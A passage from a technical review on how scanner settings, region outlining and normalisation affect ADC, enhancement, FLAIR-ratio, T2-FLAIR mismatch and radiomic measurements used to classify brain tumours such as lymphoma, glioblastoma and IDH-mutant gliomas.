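The effect may be larger in some tumours. In Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues' patients, glioblastomas had about three times the blood volume of normal white matter, while lymphomas had slightly less than white matter. Blood supply could therefore explain part of the difference in ADC between the two tumours, and changing the b-value could alter that difference.

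### How closely repeat scans agree

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) publishes a profile for ADC that specifies how to scan and how much precision to expect. An update, *The QIBA Profile for Diffusion-Weighted MRI* (Boss, Malyarenko and Partridge, 2024), proposes that a change of more than 8% in the mean ADC of a brain lesion is a true change, with 95% confidence. For a lesion with a mean ADC of 0.81, that is a change of about 0.065. The limit is based on a within-subject coefficient of variation of 2.6%, which comes from only two studies of brain lesions. The previous version set the limit at 11%.

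The 8% limit applies when the same reader measures the same patient on the same scanner with the same protocol. It is meant for detecting change over time, for example during treatment. A constant bias in the scanner's measurements cancels out in that comparison, but not when a classifier compares one patient's ADC with a cut-off from another hospital.

Grech-Sollars and colleagues tested how well diffusion measurements agree between hospitals. They scanned nine healthy volunteers on eight scanners at five UK centres, with four to eight volunteers on each scanner. Four were 1.5 tesla Siemens scanners and four were 3 tesla Philips scanners, and the centres kept their own clinical protocols. The coefficient of variation for ADC between scanners was 2.4% in grey matter and 3.0% in white matter. The study's mean of 2.6% across both tissues also includes three related diffusion measures and repeat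 scans on the same scanner.

Those percentages describe averages over all the grey or white matter in the brain, and agreement was worse in smaller regions. Between scanners, ADC varied by 10.2% in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and by 14.2% in the brainstem. With 10.2% variation, readings of the same thalamus on two scanners could differ by 0.22, almost as much as the 0.24 gap Geng and colleagues reported between lymphomas and high-grade gliomas. Some of this variation probably came from aligning the images and outlining small structures, so ADC might vary less in a large tumour.

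Phantom scans show how repeatable ADC measurements can be without a patient. In *Multi-institution longitudinal apparent diffusion coefficient measurements in a diffusion weighted imaging phantom*, Moore, Bull and colleagues (2025) scanned one phantom on six machines at four UK institutions, four times over 18 months. All six were 1.5-tesla Siemens scanners running the same protocol. Within one session, the repeatability coefficient was only about 0.01. Across all machines and visits, 95% of the errors lay between −0.06 and +0.07. Part of that spread comes from uncertainty about the phantom's temperature, which affects its true ADC and which the team could measure only to the nearest degree.

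Carr, Keenan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying multi‐institutional ADC measurement variability of 1.5 T MR‐Linacs*, scanned a phantom and a healthy volunteer on three machines that combine MRI with radiotherapy. The coefficient of variation in ADC between machines was 0.1% for the phantom's central tube of water. For the volunteer's whole brain it was about 5%, with average ADCs of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.89 on the three machines. One volunteer is too few to establish a general figure, and these are not ordinary diagnostic scanners.

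Tumours are harder to measure than phantoms or healthy brain because they can contain dead tissue and old bleeding, and readers can disagree about where their edges are. The 2.6% in the QIBA profile suggests that, on one scanner, brain lesions can be measured about as consistently as healthy tissue, but it does not cover a change of scanner or reader.

### Cut-offs for lymphoma

Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues derived their cut-offs from 16 lymphomas, 20 glioblastomas and 20 metastases, all scanned on one machine. Every patient had a single, strongly enhancing mass surrounded by swelling, so radiologists could easily confuse the three tumour types. The team outlined the enhancing core on each slice and left out dead tissue and blood. Mean ADC was 0.73 in lymphoma, 1.02 in glioblastoma and 1.03 in metastasis. A cut-off of 0.81 correctly classified 14 of the 16 lymphomas and 34 of the 40 other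 tumours.

The paper's "accuracy" of 0.903 for this measurement is the AUC, according to its methods section, not the share of correct labels. At the cut-off of 0.81, 48 of 56 labels were correct, or 86%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team chose the cut-off using the same patients. A separate test group of 18 tumours included only one lymphoma, so it provides little evidence about whether the cut-off works in new patients.

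In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Diffusion-Weighted Imaging Method*, Du, He and Lin (2022) pooled 18 studies with 380 lymphomas and 704 high-grade gliomas. The pooled sensitivity was 82%, the specificity 87% and the AUC 0.90. Sensitivity was 93% in studies with fewer than 50 patients but 77% in larger ones, which suggests that the small studies raised the pooled sensitivity.

Each study behind these figures used its own cut-off, and those for mean ADC ranged from 0.69 to 1.3. Other studies used the lowest ADC in the tumour, the highest, a percentile, or the ratio of the tumour's ADC to that of normal brain. The pooled sensitivity therefore describes how well ADC can work after a hospital has tuned the cut-off to its own patients and methods.

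Three further studies compared lymphoma with glioblastoma alone:

- Ahn, Shin and colleagues (2014), in *Differentiation between Primary Cerebral Lymphoma and Glioblastoma Using the Apparent Diffusion Coefficient*, studied 25 lymphomas and 62 glioblastomas.
- Ko, Tai and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiation between Glioblastoma Multiforme and Primary Cerebral Lymphoma*, studied 22 lymphomas and 104 glioblastomas.
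- Eisenhut, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Classification of Primary Cerebral Lymphoma and Glioblastoma Featuring Dynamic Susceptibility Contrast*, studied 37 of each, matched for age and sex.

The table gives their cut-offs for mean ADC, along with that of Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues. A reading below the cut-off counts as lymphoma.

| Study | Region | Cut-off | Lymphomas correct | Other tumours correct | AUC |
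|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues | Whole enhancing core | 0.81 | 88% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Whole tumour | 0.98 | 85% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Five small circles | 0.83 | 50% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Ahn and colleagues | One small circle | 0.90 | 85% | 54% | 0.64 |
| Ko and colleagues | Small circle in the most strongly enhancing part | 0.77 | 64% | 84% | 0.78 |
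| Eisenhut and colleagues | Enhancing part with the highest blood volume | 1.07 | 81% | 62% | 0.76 |

The mass in the opening case, at 0.80, would count as lymphoma under every cut-off except Ko and colleagues'. A mass at 0.95 would count as lymphoma only under Eisenhut and colleagues' cut-off and Ahn and colleagues' whole-tumour cut-off. "Low" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the explanation includes the measurement method.

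### How the region of interest changes the answer

Differences in scanners and patients could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Ahn and colleagues ruled out both by measuring the same scans in three ways. Two neuroradiologists outlined the whole tumour on consecutive slices, then placed five 10 mm² circles on enhancing tissue, and finally placed a single 20 mm² circle. Each time they avoided visible dead tissue, cysts and bleeding.

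With the whole-tumour outline, mean ADC was 0.87 in lymphoma and 1.28 in glioblastoma. With five circles, it was 0.73 and 0.85. The gap between the tumours shrank from 0.41 to 0.12 because the glioblastoma average fell further. An average glioblastoma measured with circles would therefore fall below the whole-tumour cut-off of 0.98, which would suggest lymphoma.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that microscopic patches of dead tissue in glioblastomas raise the mean ADC over the whole tumour, and that measuring only a few small circles can miss these patches. Readers also agreed most closely when they measured the whole tumour, with an ICC of 0.96 for mean ADC, compared with 0.78 for five circles and 0.72 for one.

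Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives a cut-off of 0.72 for the lowest ADC in the five circles, but a table gives 0.69. Several p-values are also much larger than they should be given the reported averages and spreads. The broad contrast between the methods is therefore more reliable than any individual cut-off.

Eisenhut and colleagues measured both the enhancing area with the highest blood volume and the whole enhancing lesion, including its dead and cystic parts. They preferred the smaller region and considered the wider spread of the whole-lesion values a disadvantage. But the gap between the tumours was also wider when the whole lesion was measured. Applying the AUC formula for normal distributions to their averages and spreads gives 0.76 for the small region and 0.75 for the whole lesion, so the choice of region made little difference to how well the values separated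 the tumours.

Du and colleagues also found similar results whether studies measured the whole tumour or only a solid part. Pooled sensitivity was 83% and specificity 88% for the whole tumour, compared with 79% and 86% for a solid part. Either approach can work if the cut-off comes from the same kind of region as the patient's measurement.

The lowest ADC in a tumour is a less dependable reason for a classification than the average ADC. In Ahn and colleagues' patients, it had an AUC of 0.84 when measured within five circles but only 0.58 over the whole tumour. Eisenhut and colleagues found no significant difference in minimum ADC between the tumour types in either of their regions. The lowest of thousands of voxels may be an artefact, and a larger outline is more likely to include one. If an explanation reports a "minimum ADC" without describing the region, the value could reflect densely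 packed cells or a single bad voxel.

### Dead tissue, bleeding and distortion

Water moves easily through dead tissue, so even a small amount inside the tumour outline can raise the average ADC. Ko and colleagues measured a median ADC of 0.71 in the most strongly enhancing part of lymphomas and 1.69 in their dead centres. If dead tissue with an ADC of 1.69 filled one-tenth of a lymphoma's outline and the rest had an ADC of 0.71, the average would be 0.81. That is above their cut-off of 0.77, although the living tumour would be just as dense.

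Including dead tissue can still help separate glioblastoma from lymphoma, because it is more common in glioblastoma. Ko and colleagues saw it in 97% of glioblastomas and 36% of lymphomas. If a classifier uses the average over the whole lesion, a low ADC may therefore reflect little dead tissue rather than densely packed cells. A doctor who took it as evidence of dense cells would then misunderstand the result, even if the label was correct and the explanation named the right feature.

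Bleeding can also distort the ADC, because the iron in old blood disturbs the magnetic field and can produce false readings nearby. Ahn and colleagues think this is why the lowest ADC over the whole tumour failed to separate their patients. Ko and colleagues used T1-weighted images and a sequence sensitive to blood to keep their circles away from bleeding, but a program that copies an outline onto the ADC map may not check for bleeding.

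Air in the sinuses also disturbs the magnetic field. Most diffusion scans use echo-planar imaging, a fast method that reduces blurring from movement but can stretch or shift the image near air and bone. Readers often draw the outline on a contrast-enhanced T1 image, where the tumour edge is clear, and software transfers it to the ADC map. If the map is distorted, the outline may include swelling or healthy tissue. Carr and colleagues list such misalignment as a possible cause of variation in their volunteer.

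### When scan noise can reverse the reason

Suppose repeated ADC readings of a tumour have a standard deviation of 2.6%. At an ADC of 0.81, that is 0.021, so two scans of unchanged tissue can differ by about 0.06 (2.77 × 0.021). The same tumour could read 0.78 one day and 0.84 the next. With a cut-off of 0.81, a program could give "low ADC" as a reason for classifying the tumour as lymphoma after the first scan but not the second.

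The ADC in the opening case is close enough to 0.81 for variation between scans to matter. If the mass's true ADC were 0.80, about one scan in three would measure it above 0.81, but such a measurement would be extremely unlikely if the true ADC were 0.70.

Most patients are not so close to the cut-off. A single reading should fall within 0.04 of the true value 95% of the time. If the values in Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues' study follow bell curves, about 20% of lymphomas and 9% of glioblastomas lie within 0.04 of the 0.81 cut-off. For the rest, ordinary scan noise would rarely move a reading across the cut-off. Changing the outlining method is a greater danger. In Ahn and colleagues' study, it changed the average glioblastoma reading by 0.43, about seven times the difference expected between two scans.

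### Which tumour types "low ADC" can separate

Low ADC is sound supporting evidence for lymphoma over glioblastoma when the reading is well below a cut-off obtained in the same way. Given Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues' averages and spreads, a reading of 0.65 is about 12 times as likely in a lymphoma as in a glioblastoma, while a reading of 0.80 is only about 2.6 times as likely. Both are below 0.81, so describing them only as "low" hides a large difference in the strength of the evidence. ADC may also add little to other measurements. Geng and colleagues found that combining it with their chemical measurement of fat gave only a small and uncertain improvement over the fat measurement alone.

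A low ADC also favours lymphoma over metastasis, but the evidence comes from fewer patients. In Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues' study, metastases had almost the same average ADC and spread of values as glioblastomas, so a low ADC is evidence against both. However, the cut-off came from only 20 metastases, and more than half of those in the full study came from lung cancer. Metastases from other organs could have a different typical ADC.

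The ADC of the tumour itself is not a sound reason for classifying a tumour as glioblastoma rather than metastasis, because the two averages, 1.02 and 1.03, are practically identical. *Differentiating brain metastasis from glioblastoma by time-dependent diffusion MRI* also reports no significant difference in ADC between the enhancing parts of the two tumours, and the review *Diffusion Weighted Imaging in Neuro-Oncology* reaches the same conclusion from earlier work.

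The swelling around the tumour is somewhat more informative. Glioblastoma cells spread into it and restrict the movement of water, whereas the swelling around a metastasis is mostly fluid. A low ADC in this zone therefore suggests glioblastoma. *The Value of Diffusion Tensor Imaging in Differentiating High-Grade Gliomas* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2014) pooled nine studies that measured mean diffusivity, which is closely related to ADC. Mean diffusivity in the zone around the tumour was 1.49 standard deviations lower for high-grade gliomas than for metastases. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85 if both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

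Neska-Matuszewska and colleagues obtained much weaker results. In the zone around the tumour, the AUC was 0.63 for mean ADC and 0.72 for minimum ADC. They averaged over the whole zone, which may have diluted the effect of tumour cells close to the edge. In one glioblastoma that Ko and colleagues measured, ADC rose from 1.30 beside the tumour to 1.43 near the outer border of the swelling. Because results differ so much between studies, ADC around the tumour is at best a weak reason for choosing glioblastoma over metastasis. An explanation that cites low ADC also has to include its location, because low ADC points towards lymphoma inside the mass but towards glioblastoma in the surrounding swelling.

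ADC is also a poor reason for choosing between glioblastoma and oligodendroglioma, a type of IDH-mutant glioma. *Correlation of ADC values of adult brain tumors with the diagnosis*, a multicentre study, could not separate the two tumours by ADC, perhaps because their cell densities are similar. The sample was small, so the study may have missed a modest difference.

Grist, Withey and colleagues (2019) studied 49 children from four UK hospitals in *Distinguishing between paediatric brain tumour types using multi-parametric magnetic resonance imaging*. They found a wider gap in mean ADC between two children's tumours, with about 1.5 in pilocytic astrocytoma, which grows slowly, and 0.9 in medulloblastoma, which grows fast and has densely packed cells. The reported AUC was only 0.75, although bell curves with those averages and spreads would give more than 0.9. Low ADC is therefore reasonable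 evidence for medulloblastoma over pilocytic astrocytoma, but it is uncertain how strong that evidence is. In an adult, an ADC of 0.9 would fall between the typical values for lymphoma and glioblastoma.

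## Contrast enhancement and FLAIR ratios

Brightness on T1-weighted and FLAIR images has no physical unit, so researchers usually divide one signal by another to compare patients. This cancels some scanner effects but not others, and the result can depend heavily on which two signals they choose.

### The enhancement ratio

The enhancement ratio is the relative rise in a tumour's T1-weighted signal after the contrast injection:

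enhancement ratio = (post − pre) / pre

If the signal is 400 before the injection and 600 after it, the ratio is 0.50. Doubling the scanner's gain, the factor by which it amplifies the signal, for both scans would change the readings to 800 and 1,200 but leave the ratio at 0.50. However, the gain can change between the two scans. If it were 10% higher only for the second scan, the 600 would become 660 and the ratio would be 0.65, an error of 30%.

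The ratio also varies for reasons unrelated to gain. A larger dose usually makes the tumour brighter, and some agents brighten it more than others at the same dose. The delay after injection matters because the agent leaks into the tumour over several minutes and later washes out. Field strength changes how tissue responds to the agent. Corticosteroids make tumour vessels less leaky, so they can lower the ratio even if the tumour has not shrunk.

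The enhancement ratio also depends on the type of sequence and its timing. The contrast agent shortens T1, the time constant with which hydrogen nuclei recover after a radio pulse. In a simple spin-echo image, the signal is roughly proportional to 1 − exp(−TR/T1), where TR is the time between pulses. Suppose the agent halves a tumour's T1 from 1,400 to 700 ms. The enhancement ratio is then 0.70 at a TR of 500 ms but only 0.56 at a TR of 800 ms, although the tumour, dose and delay are the same.

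### Why z-scored images give meaningless ratios

Rescaling an image by its mean and standard deviation, as Liang and colleagues did, turns brightness values into z-scores. Zero then stands for average brightness instead of no signal, so dividing by a z-score makes little sense.

Suppose two tumours both have a z-score of 1.9 after contrast, but before contrast one had a z-score of −0.1 and the other +0.1. The formula gives (1.9 + 0.1) / −0.1, or −20, for the first and (1.9 − 0.1) / 0.1, or +18, for the second. A classifier would receive values at opposite extremes for tumours that looked almost the same before the injection.

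A team that downloads a public dataset of z-scored images can easily make this mistake, because the software still returns a number. The team can recover the original ratio only if the dataset includes each image's original mean and standard deviation.

Subtracting the z-scores is safer than dividing them. In the example, the differences are 2.0 and 1.8, which reflects how similar the tumours are. But a large enhancing tumour also raises the mean and standard deviation of the post-contrast image, so z-scoring that image separately hides part of the rise in signal.

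Rescaling can affect other features too. For *Influence of image preprocessing on reproducibility and longitudinal repeatability analysis*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) scanned a phantom on two machines of the same model. Before computing many radiomic features, software groups similar brightness values into steps. Z-scoring reduced the number of stable features when the steps had a fixed width, but had little effect when the software used a fixed number of steps. This would be expected mathematically, since a fixed number of steps stretches to fit the image's brightness range.

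### White-matter normalisation and T1 mapping

One way to correct for a change in gain is to divide the tumour's signal by that of normal-looking white matter in the same image. In the earlier example, suppose white matter has a signal of 500 before contrast. It barely enhances, so a 10% higher gain on the second scan would raise it to 550. The tumour's normalised signal is 400/500, or 0.80, before contrast and 660/550, or 1.20, after it, so the enhancement ratio is again 0.50.

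This works only if the white matter is healthy and the gain is the same at both places in the image. It doesn't correct for the dose, the delay or the TR. In the TR example, white matter would have the same signal before and after contrast at either setting, so the normalised ratios would still be 0.70 and 0.56. It also doesn't work on z-scored images, because white matter can have a z-score near zero. Z-scoring would not change a ratio of differences, such as (tumour − fluid) / (white matter − fluid), because the subtraction removes the shift and the division removes the scale.

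In quantitative T1 mapping, the scanner takes several images with different timings, and software estimates the T1 of each voxel. The agent's concentration is proportional to the change in 1/T1. If T1 falls from 1.4 to 0.7 seconds, that change is 1/0.7 − 1/1.4, or 0.71 per second, whatever the gain or TR. T1 mapping is therefore the better remedy for differences between scanners, but the result still depends on the dose, the agent and the delay.

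Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiation Between Primary Central Nervous System Lymphoma and Atypical Glioblastoma*, chose white-matter ratios over T1 and T2 mapping because mapping takes longer, needs complex processing and is not routine. Few hospitals collect the images needed for mapping, so white-matter normalisation is the only one of the two remedies available for most existing scans.

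### Which tumour types enhancement can separate

Glioblastoma, lymphoma, metastasis and meningioma all normally enhance, so enhancement mainly helps to separate them from lower-grade IDH-mutant gliomas. The pattern of enhancement is more useful than its degree for telling the four apart. A ring around a centre of dead tissue suggests glioblastoma or metastasis, solid enhancement suggests lymphoma, and a broad base on the dura, the outer membrane around the brain, suggests meningioma. *Differentiation between multifocal CNS lymphoma and glioblastoma based on MRI criteria* reports the same difference between ring and solid patterns in patients with several tumours.

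Han and colleagues tested whether signal ratios help tell lymphoma from glioblastoma when the enhancement pattern does not. They studied 93 lymphomas and 48 glioblastomas without visible dead tissue, from three hospitals with different scanners and protocols. None of the patients had taken corticosteroids before the scan. Two radiologists outlined each tumour, and the team divided its average signal by that of white matter on the opposite side of the brain. The table gives the average ratios.

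| Tumour signal / white-matter signal | Lymphoma, first two hospitals | Glioblastoma, first two hospitals | Lymphoma, third hospital | Glioblastoma, third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 before contrast | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| T1 after contrast | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| T2 | 1.26 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| T2 ratio / T1 ratio before contrast | 2.16 | 3.84 | 2.03 | 3.05 |

The paper reports no significant difference in the post-contrast ratio, but its statistics are inconsistent. The averages and spreads in the first two hospitals imply a p-value below 0.05, not the published 0.53. The published average for all glioblastomas, 2.30, is higher than both of the averages it combines. The separation is weak whatever the correct p-value is. If the ratios are normally distributed, the published averages and spreads give an AUC of about 0.62 in the first two hospitals and 0.60 in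 the third.

In the same data, "strong enhancement" would favour lymphoma if it meant a bright post-contrast image, but glioblastoma if it meant a large enhancement ratio. Lymphomas were slightly brighter than glioblastomas after contrast, but they were also brighter before it. Calculated from the averages in the table, the relative rise in signal was about 2.9 for lymphoma and 3.7 for glioblastoma in the first two hospitals, and 2.5 and 2.6, respectively, in the third.

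Han and colleagues cite an earlier study by Anwar's group in which enhancement ratios separated lymphoma from glioblastoma with an AUC of 0.92. They suggest that differences in patients, sequence settings, contrast dose and timing could explain why their own results differed. They also excluded glioblastomas with visible dead tissue, which made the two tumours harder to tell apart than in typical cases.

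The T2 ratio divided by the pre-contrast T1 ratio separated the tumours better. In the first two hospitals, a cut-off on this number correctly labelled 63 of 66 lymphomas and 21 of 32 glioblastomas. In the third, it correctly labelled all 27 lymphomas but only 7 of 16 glioblastomas. The glioblastoma average was closer to the lymphomas there, at 3.05 instead of 3.84. The patients or the scanners could have caused this shift, but dividing by white matter did not prevent it. The published "AUCs" of 0.81 and 0.72 are averages of sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off, so they do not measure performance across the full range.

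The two radiologists agreed well on the ratios, with ICCs of 0.88 to 0.91. Since they measured the same images, their agreement is little evidence that the ratios would be stable across scanners. Han and colleagues say it is unclear how equipment and scan settings affect such ratios.

### Two meanings of "FLAIR ratio"

A FLAIR ratio can compare a tumour with normal tissue or compare two images of the same tumour:

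FLAIR-to-white-matter ratio = tumour FLAIR signal / white-matter FLAIR signal

FLAIR-to-T2 ratio = tumour FLAIR signal / tumour T2 signal

If a tumour has a signal of 450 on FLAIR and 900 on T2, and white matter has a signal of 300 on both, the tumour's FLAIR-to-white-matter ratio is 1.5 and its FLAIR-to-T2 ratio is 0.5. The first ratio is high because the tumour is brighter than white matter on FLAIR, and the second is low because the tumour is much darker on FLAIR than on T2. An explanation that mentions only "a high FLAIR ratio" or "a low FLAIR ratio" could refer to either ratio.

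Scanner gain also affects the two ratios differently. Doubling the gain of the T2 image alone would halve the FLAIR-to-T2 ratio to 0.25 but leave the FLAIR-to-white-matter ratio unchanged. Dividing both tumour signals by white matter first avoids this problem. *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* uses the inverse ratio, T2 over FLAIR, after such a correction, and passes it to a language model.

### The T2-FLAIR mismatch sign

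IDH-mutant gliomas include astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas. Oligodendrogliomas, unlike astrocytomas, have also lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. Some astrocytomas are evenly bright on T2 but comparatively dark on FLAIR except for a bright rim, a pattern called the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign. *The T2-FLAIR mismatch sign in oncologic neuroradiology* (Dagher, Lochner and colleagues, 2023) reviews the sign's history and links the dark core to tiny cysts and wide, watery spaces between cells. Under the strict definition, the tumour must also enhance little or not at all, and larger cysts and dead tissue don't count.

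The 2017 report that linked the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign to IDH-mutant astrocytoma covered two groups, of 125 and 82 lower-grade gliomas. According to Dagher and colleagues, specificity was 100% in both groups, but sensitivity was 22% and 46%. A later meta-analysis of 1,933 patients put specificity at 99% and sensitivity at 42%. At those values, the sign's presence multiplies the odds of astrocytoma by about 42, while its absence lowers them by about 40%. *The clinical significance of the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign*, a population-based study, found the sign in 12 of 50 IDH-mutant astrocytomas.

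False positives appeared as more teams used the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign. Dagher and colleagues know of only two under the strict definition in adults with suspected glioma, an oligodendroglioma and a glioma without an IDH mutation. However, *Clinicopathological analysis of T2-FLAIR mismatch sign in lower-grade gliomas* reports the sign in 1 of 20 oligodendrogliomas and 1 of 22 astrocytomas without the mutation. When another team cited in the review accepted uneven T2 signal and some enhancement, 12 of 42 oligodendrogliomas qualified.

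The sign is also less specific in children. In a study of 349 children with low-grade brain tumours, it appeared in 9 of 24 dysembryoplastic neuroepithelial tumours, a slow-growing type that often causes epilepsy. Most research on the sign included only lower-grade gliomas, which may partly explain its perfect specificity. That specificity may not hold for a classifier that also has to recognise other tumours.

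A partial mismatch, in which only some of the tumour shows the pattern, is weaker evidence. *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5* cites a study of the most malignant gliomas that found a partial mismatch in 32 of 121 IDH-mutant tumours and 8 of 2,044 glioblastomas. A partial mismatch was very rare in glioblastoma, but glioblastomas so outnumbered IDH-mutant tumours that they still made up one in five of the tumours with a partial mismatch.

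Readers don't always agree on whether the sign is present. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The studies in the meta-analysis had kappas from 0.56 to 0.89. *Usefulness of synthetic MRI for differentiation of IDH-mutant diffuse gliomas* reports a kappa of 1.00, but in only 20 patients. Part of the difficulty is deciding how uneven a tumour can look on T2 and still count as "homogeneous".

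### How FLAIR settings change the sign

The appearance of the sign also depends on how the hospital sets up FLAIR. The scanner first inverts the magnetisation of the hydrogen nuclei, then waits for a set inversion time (TI) before producing the image. If the nuclei recover fully between repetitions, their magnetisation at that moment is proportional to

1 − 2 exp(−TI / T1)

The inversion recovery signal is zero when the inversion time (TI) equals T1 × ln 2. Cerebrospinal fluid with a T1 of 4,000 ms reaches zero at about 2,770 ms, so a scan with this inversion time suppresses the fluid's signal.

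Suppose a watery astrocytoma has a T1 of 2,500 ms. Its magnetisation would be 0.32 of the maximum at an inversion time of 2,700 ms but only 0.14 at 2,100 ms. The magnetisation of white matter with a T1 of 850 ms would fall much less, from 0.92 to 0.83. The shorter inversion time would therefore roughly halve the tumour-to-white-matter FLAIR ratio, although the tumour had not changed. Dividing by white matter can't correct this, because inversion time affects the two tissues differently.

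In *Impact of Inversion Time for FLAIR Acquisition on the T2-FLAIR Mismatch Detectability*, Kinoshita, Arita and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in patients. They examined 94 scans of 76 IDH-mutant astrocytomas from six institutions. The sign was present in 76% of scans with an inversion time below 2,400 ms, but only 34% of those with a longer one. These figures are for 3-tesla scanners. For 1.5-tesla scanners, they used an equivalent limit of 2,016 ms, based on measurements in one healthy volunteer.

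Most of that comparison was between different patients, but some patients had scans with both settings, and the sign was easier to see with the shorter time. In a separate public dataset of 112 lower-grade gliomas, sensitivity was 67% with the shorter time and 30% with the longer one. Specificity was similar, at 94% and 92%. Agreement between the two readers ranged from a kappa of 0.60 in the first group to 0.32 in the public dataset. One reader consistently applied the definition more strictly.

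Dagher and colleagues show two scans of one woman with an IDH-mutant astrocytoma, taken three weeks apart. The dark core was subtle at 1.5 tesla with an inversion time of 2,500 ms and much clearer at 3 tesla with an inversion time of 2,098 ms. Other settings changed too, so the inversion time may not explain all the difference. An explanation that relies on the sign therefore needs to include the FLAIR settings, especially if the sign is absent.

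### Turning the mismatch into a number

Software that measures the mismatch could avoid disagreements between readers. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based quantification of T2-FLAIR mismatch sign*, outlined tumours automatically and calculated

mismatch value = (tumour T2 / white-matter T2) − (tumour FLAIR / white-matter FLAIR)

For the tumour in the FLAIR ratio example, this is 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. In 218 patients with lower-grade gliomas, the average was 0.37 for IDH-mutant astrocytoma, 0.24 for oligodendroglioma and 0.07 for gliomas without an IDH mutation. The standard deviations were 0.38, 0.39 and 0.62, so the groups overlapped widely. The AUC for separating astrocytomas from the other two groups was 0.68. Based on the averages and standard deviations, it would be only about 0.59 for separating astrocytomas from oligodendrogliomas alone.

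The mismatch value also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the strict sign it was meant to measure. One possible reason is that the calculation averages over the whole tumour, including a bright rim that belongs to the sign but lowers the mismatch value. Radiologists saw the strict sign in 20 of the 66 astrocytomas and in none of the 152 other tumours. Because the correlation is so weak, a high mismatch value can't be assumed to have the near-perfect specificity that radiologists found for the visual sign.

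*T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment for differentiating IDH-mutant astrocytomas* describes a more complex approach, which z-scores both images and subtracts FLAIR from T2 in each voxel. This avoids dividing by values near zero. A model trained on 155 patients then used ten radiomic features from the resulting image. In an external test, it identified 19 of 22 astrocytomas but mislabelled 4 of 16 other gliomas as astrocytoma. Radiologists looking for the visual sign found only 9 of the 22 astrocytomas but mislabelled none of the other gliomas, so the sign was more dependable than the model when it indicated astrocytoma.

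### Predicting enhancement without a contrast injection

Images taken without contrast can contain much of the information in the enhanced image. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, trained neural networks to outline enhancing tumour using only non-contrast T1, T2 and FLAIR images. The correct outlines came from scans that also included the enhanced image. The data comprised 11,089 scanning sessions from 8,548 patients in ten datasets, covering gliomas, meningiomas, metastases, children's tumours and scans after surgery. They trained the networks on about 90% of the sessions and tested them on the other 1,109.

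The best network detected enhancement in 91.5% of the 992 test sessions that had it and correctly found none in 74.4% of the other 117. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, was 83.0%. The network estimated the volume of enhancing tumour well, accounting for about 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86), but was less accurate about the exact location. In about a quarter of enhancing cases, its outline overlapped too little with the correct one to meet the team's minimum standard.

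Eleven radiologists tried the same task on 564 of the test sessions. Their majority vote had a balanced accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 83.3% for the network on the same sessions. This shows that the unenhanced images contain information about enhancement that people often miss. The comparison doesn't measure the radiologists' everyday skill, because they had no clinical history and do not normally predict enhancement from unenhanced scans.

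The test patients were a random sample from the same ten datasets, so this was not external validation. A network could also do well by recognising which dataset an image came from, if enhancement is more common in some datasets than in others. That can't fully explain the network's performance, because balanced accuracy was still 79.0% within the team's own hospital data.

A classifier can therefore respond to enhancement without using the enhanced image. If a program receives only T1, T2 and FLAIR images and gives "strong enhancement" as its reason for a label, that reason is an inference from other signals and may be wrong. Ruffle and colleagues' network predicted enhancement in 30 of the 117 test sessions that had none.

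The same overlap makes it hard to tell which images a model uses when it has all four. If developers retrain it without the enhanced image and accuracy barely falls, the original may still have relied on that image, because the new model could be inferring enhancement from T2 and FLAIR instead. A more direct test is to alter only the enhanced image and see whether the original model's label changes. But the altered set may combine signals that never occur together in a real patient, so the model's response may not reflect how it handles ordinary scans.

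## Texture and shape features

Besides ADC and the enhancement ratio, software can compute hundreds of numbers from an outlined tumour. Most describe the tumour's shape or the pattern of light and dark inside it. Doctors can't easily check these numbers by eye, and small changes in the scan, the outline or the software settings can alter them.

### First-order, shape and texture features

Many teams compute radiomic features with PyRadiomics, a free software package. Its standard settings produce 107 features per image: 18 first-order, 14 shape and 75 texture features (Zhang, Neelsen and colleagues, 2025, *In vivo variability of MRI radiomics features in prostate lesions*).

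First-order features, such as the mean and the 10th percentile, summarise the voxel values regardless of position, so shuffling the voxels inside the tumour would not change them. Shape features, such as volume, greatest diameter and sphericity, depend only on the tumour's outline. Texture features depend on how the bright and dark voxels are arranged, so shuffling would change them.

Many teams also apply filters that smooth the image or bring out its edges, then compute the first-order and texture features again from each filtered version. Mitchell-Hay, Ahearn and colleagues obtained 1,595 features from each T1-weighted brain image this way in *Investigation of the Inter- and Intrascanner Reproducibility and Repeatability of Radiomics Features* (2022).

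### A texture feature worked out by hand

A grey-level co-occurrence matrix counts how often two brightness levels occur side by side. The software first groups the voxel values into bins. The default bin width in PyRadiomics is 25, as Namdar et al. (2025) note in *Open-radiomics*, so values from 0 to just under 25 become level 1, and values from 25 to just under 50 become level 2. A row of four voxels with the values 24, 26, 24 and 26 therefore becomes 1, 2, 1, 2.

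The row contains three neighbouring pairs: 1–2, 2–1 and 1–2. Counting each pair in both directions gives six entries:

| | Neighbour at level 1 | Neighbour at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel at level 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Voxel at level 2 | 3 | 0 |

Dividing each count by six gives the proportions p(i, j). One common texture feature, called contrast, has nothing to do with contrast agents. It multiplies each proportion by the squared difference between the two levels:

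contrast = Σ (i − j)² × p(i, j)

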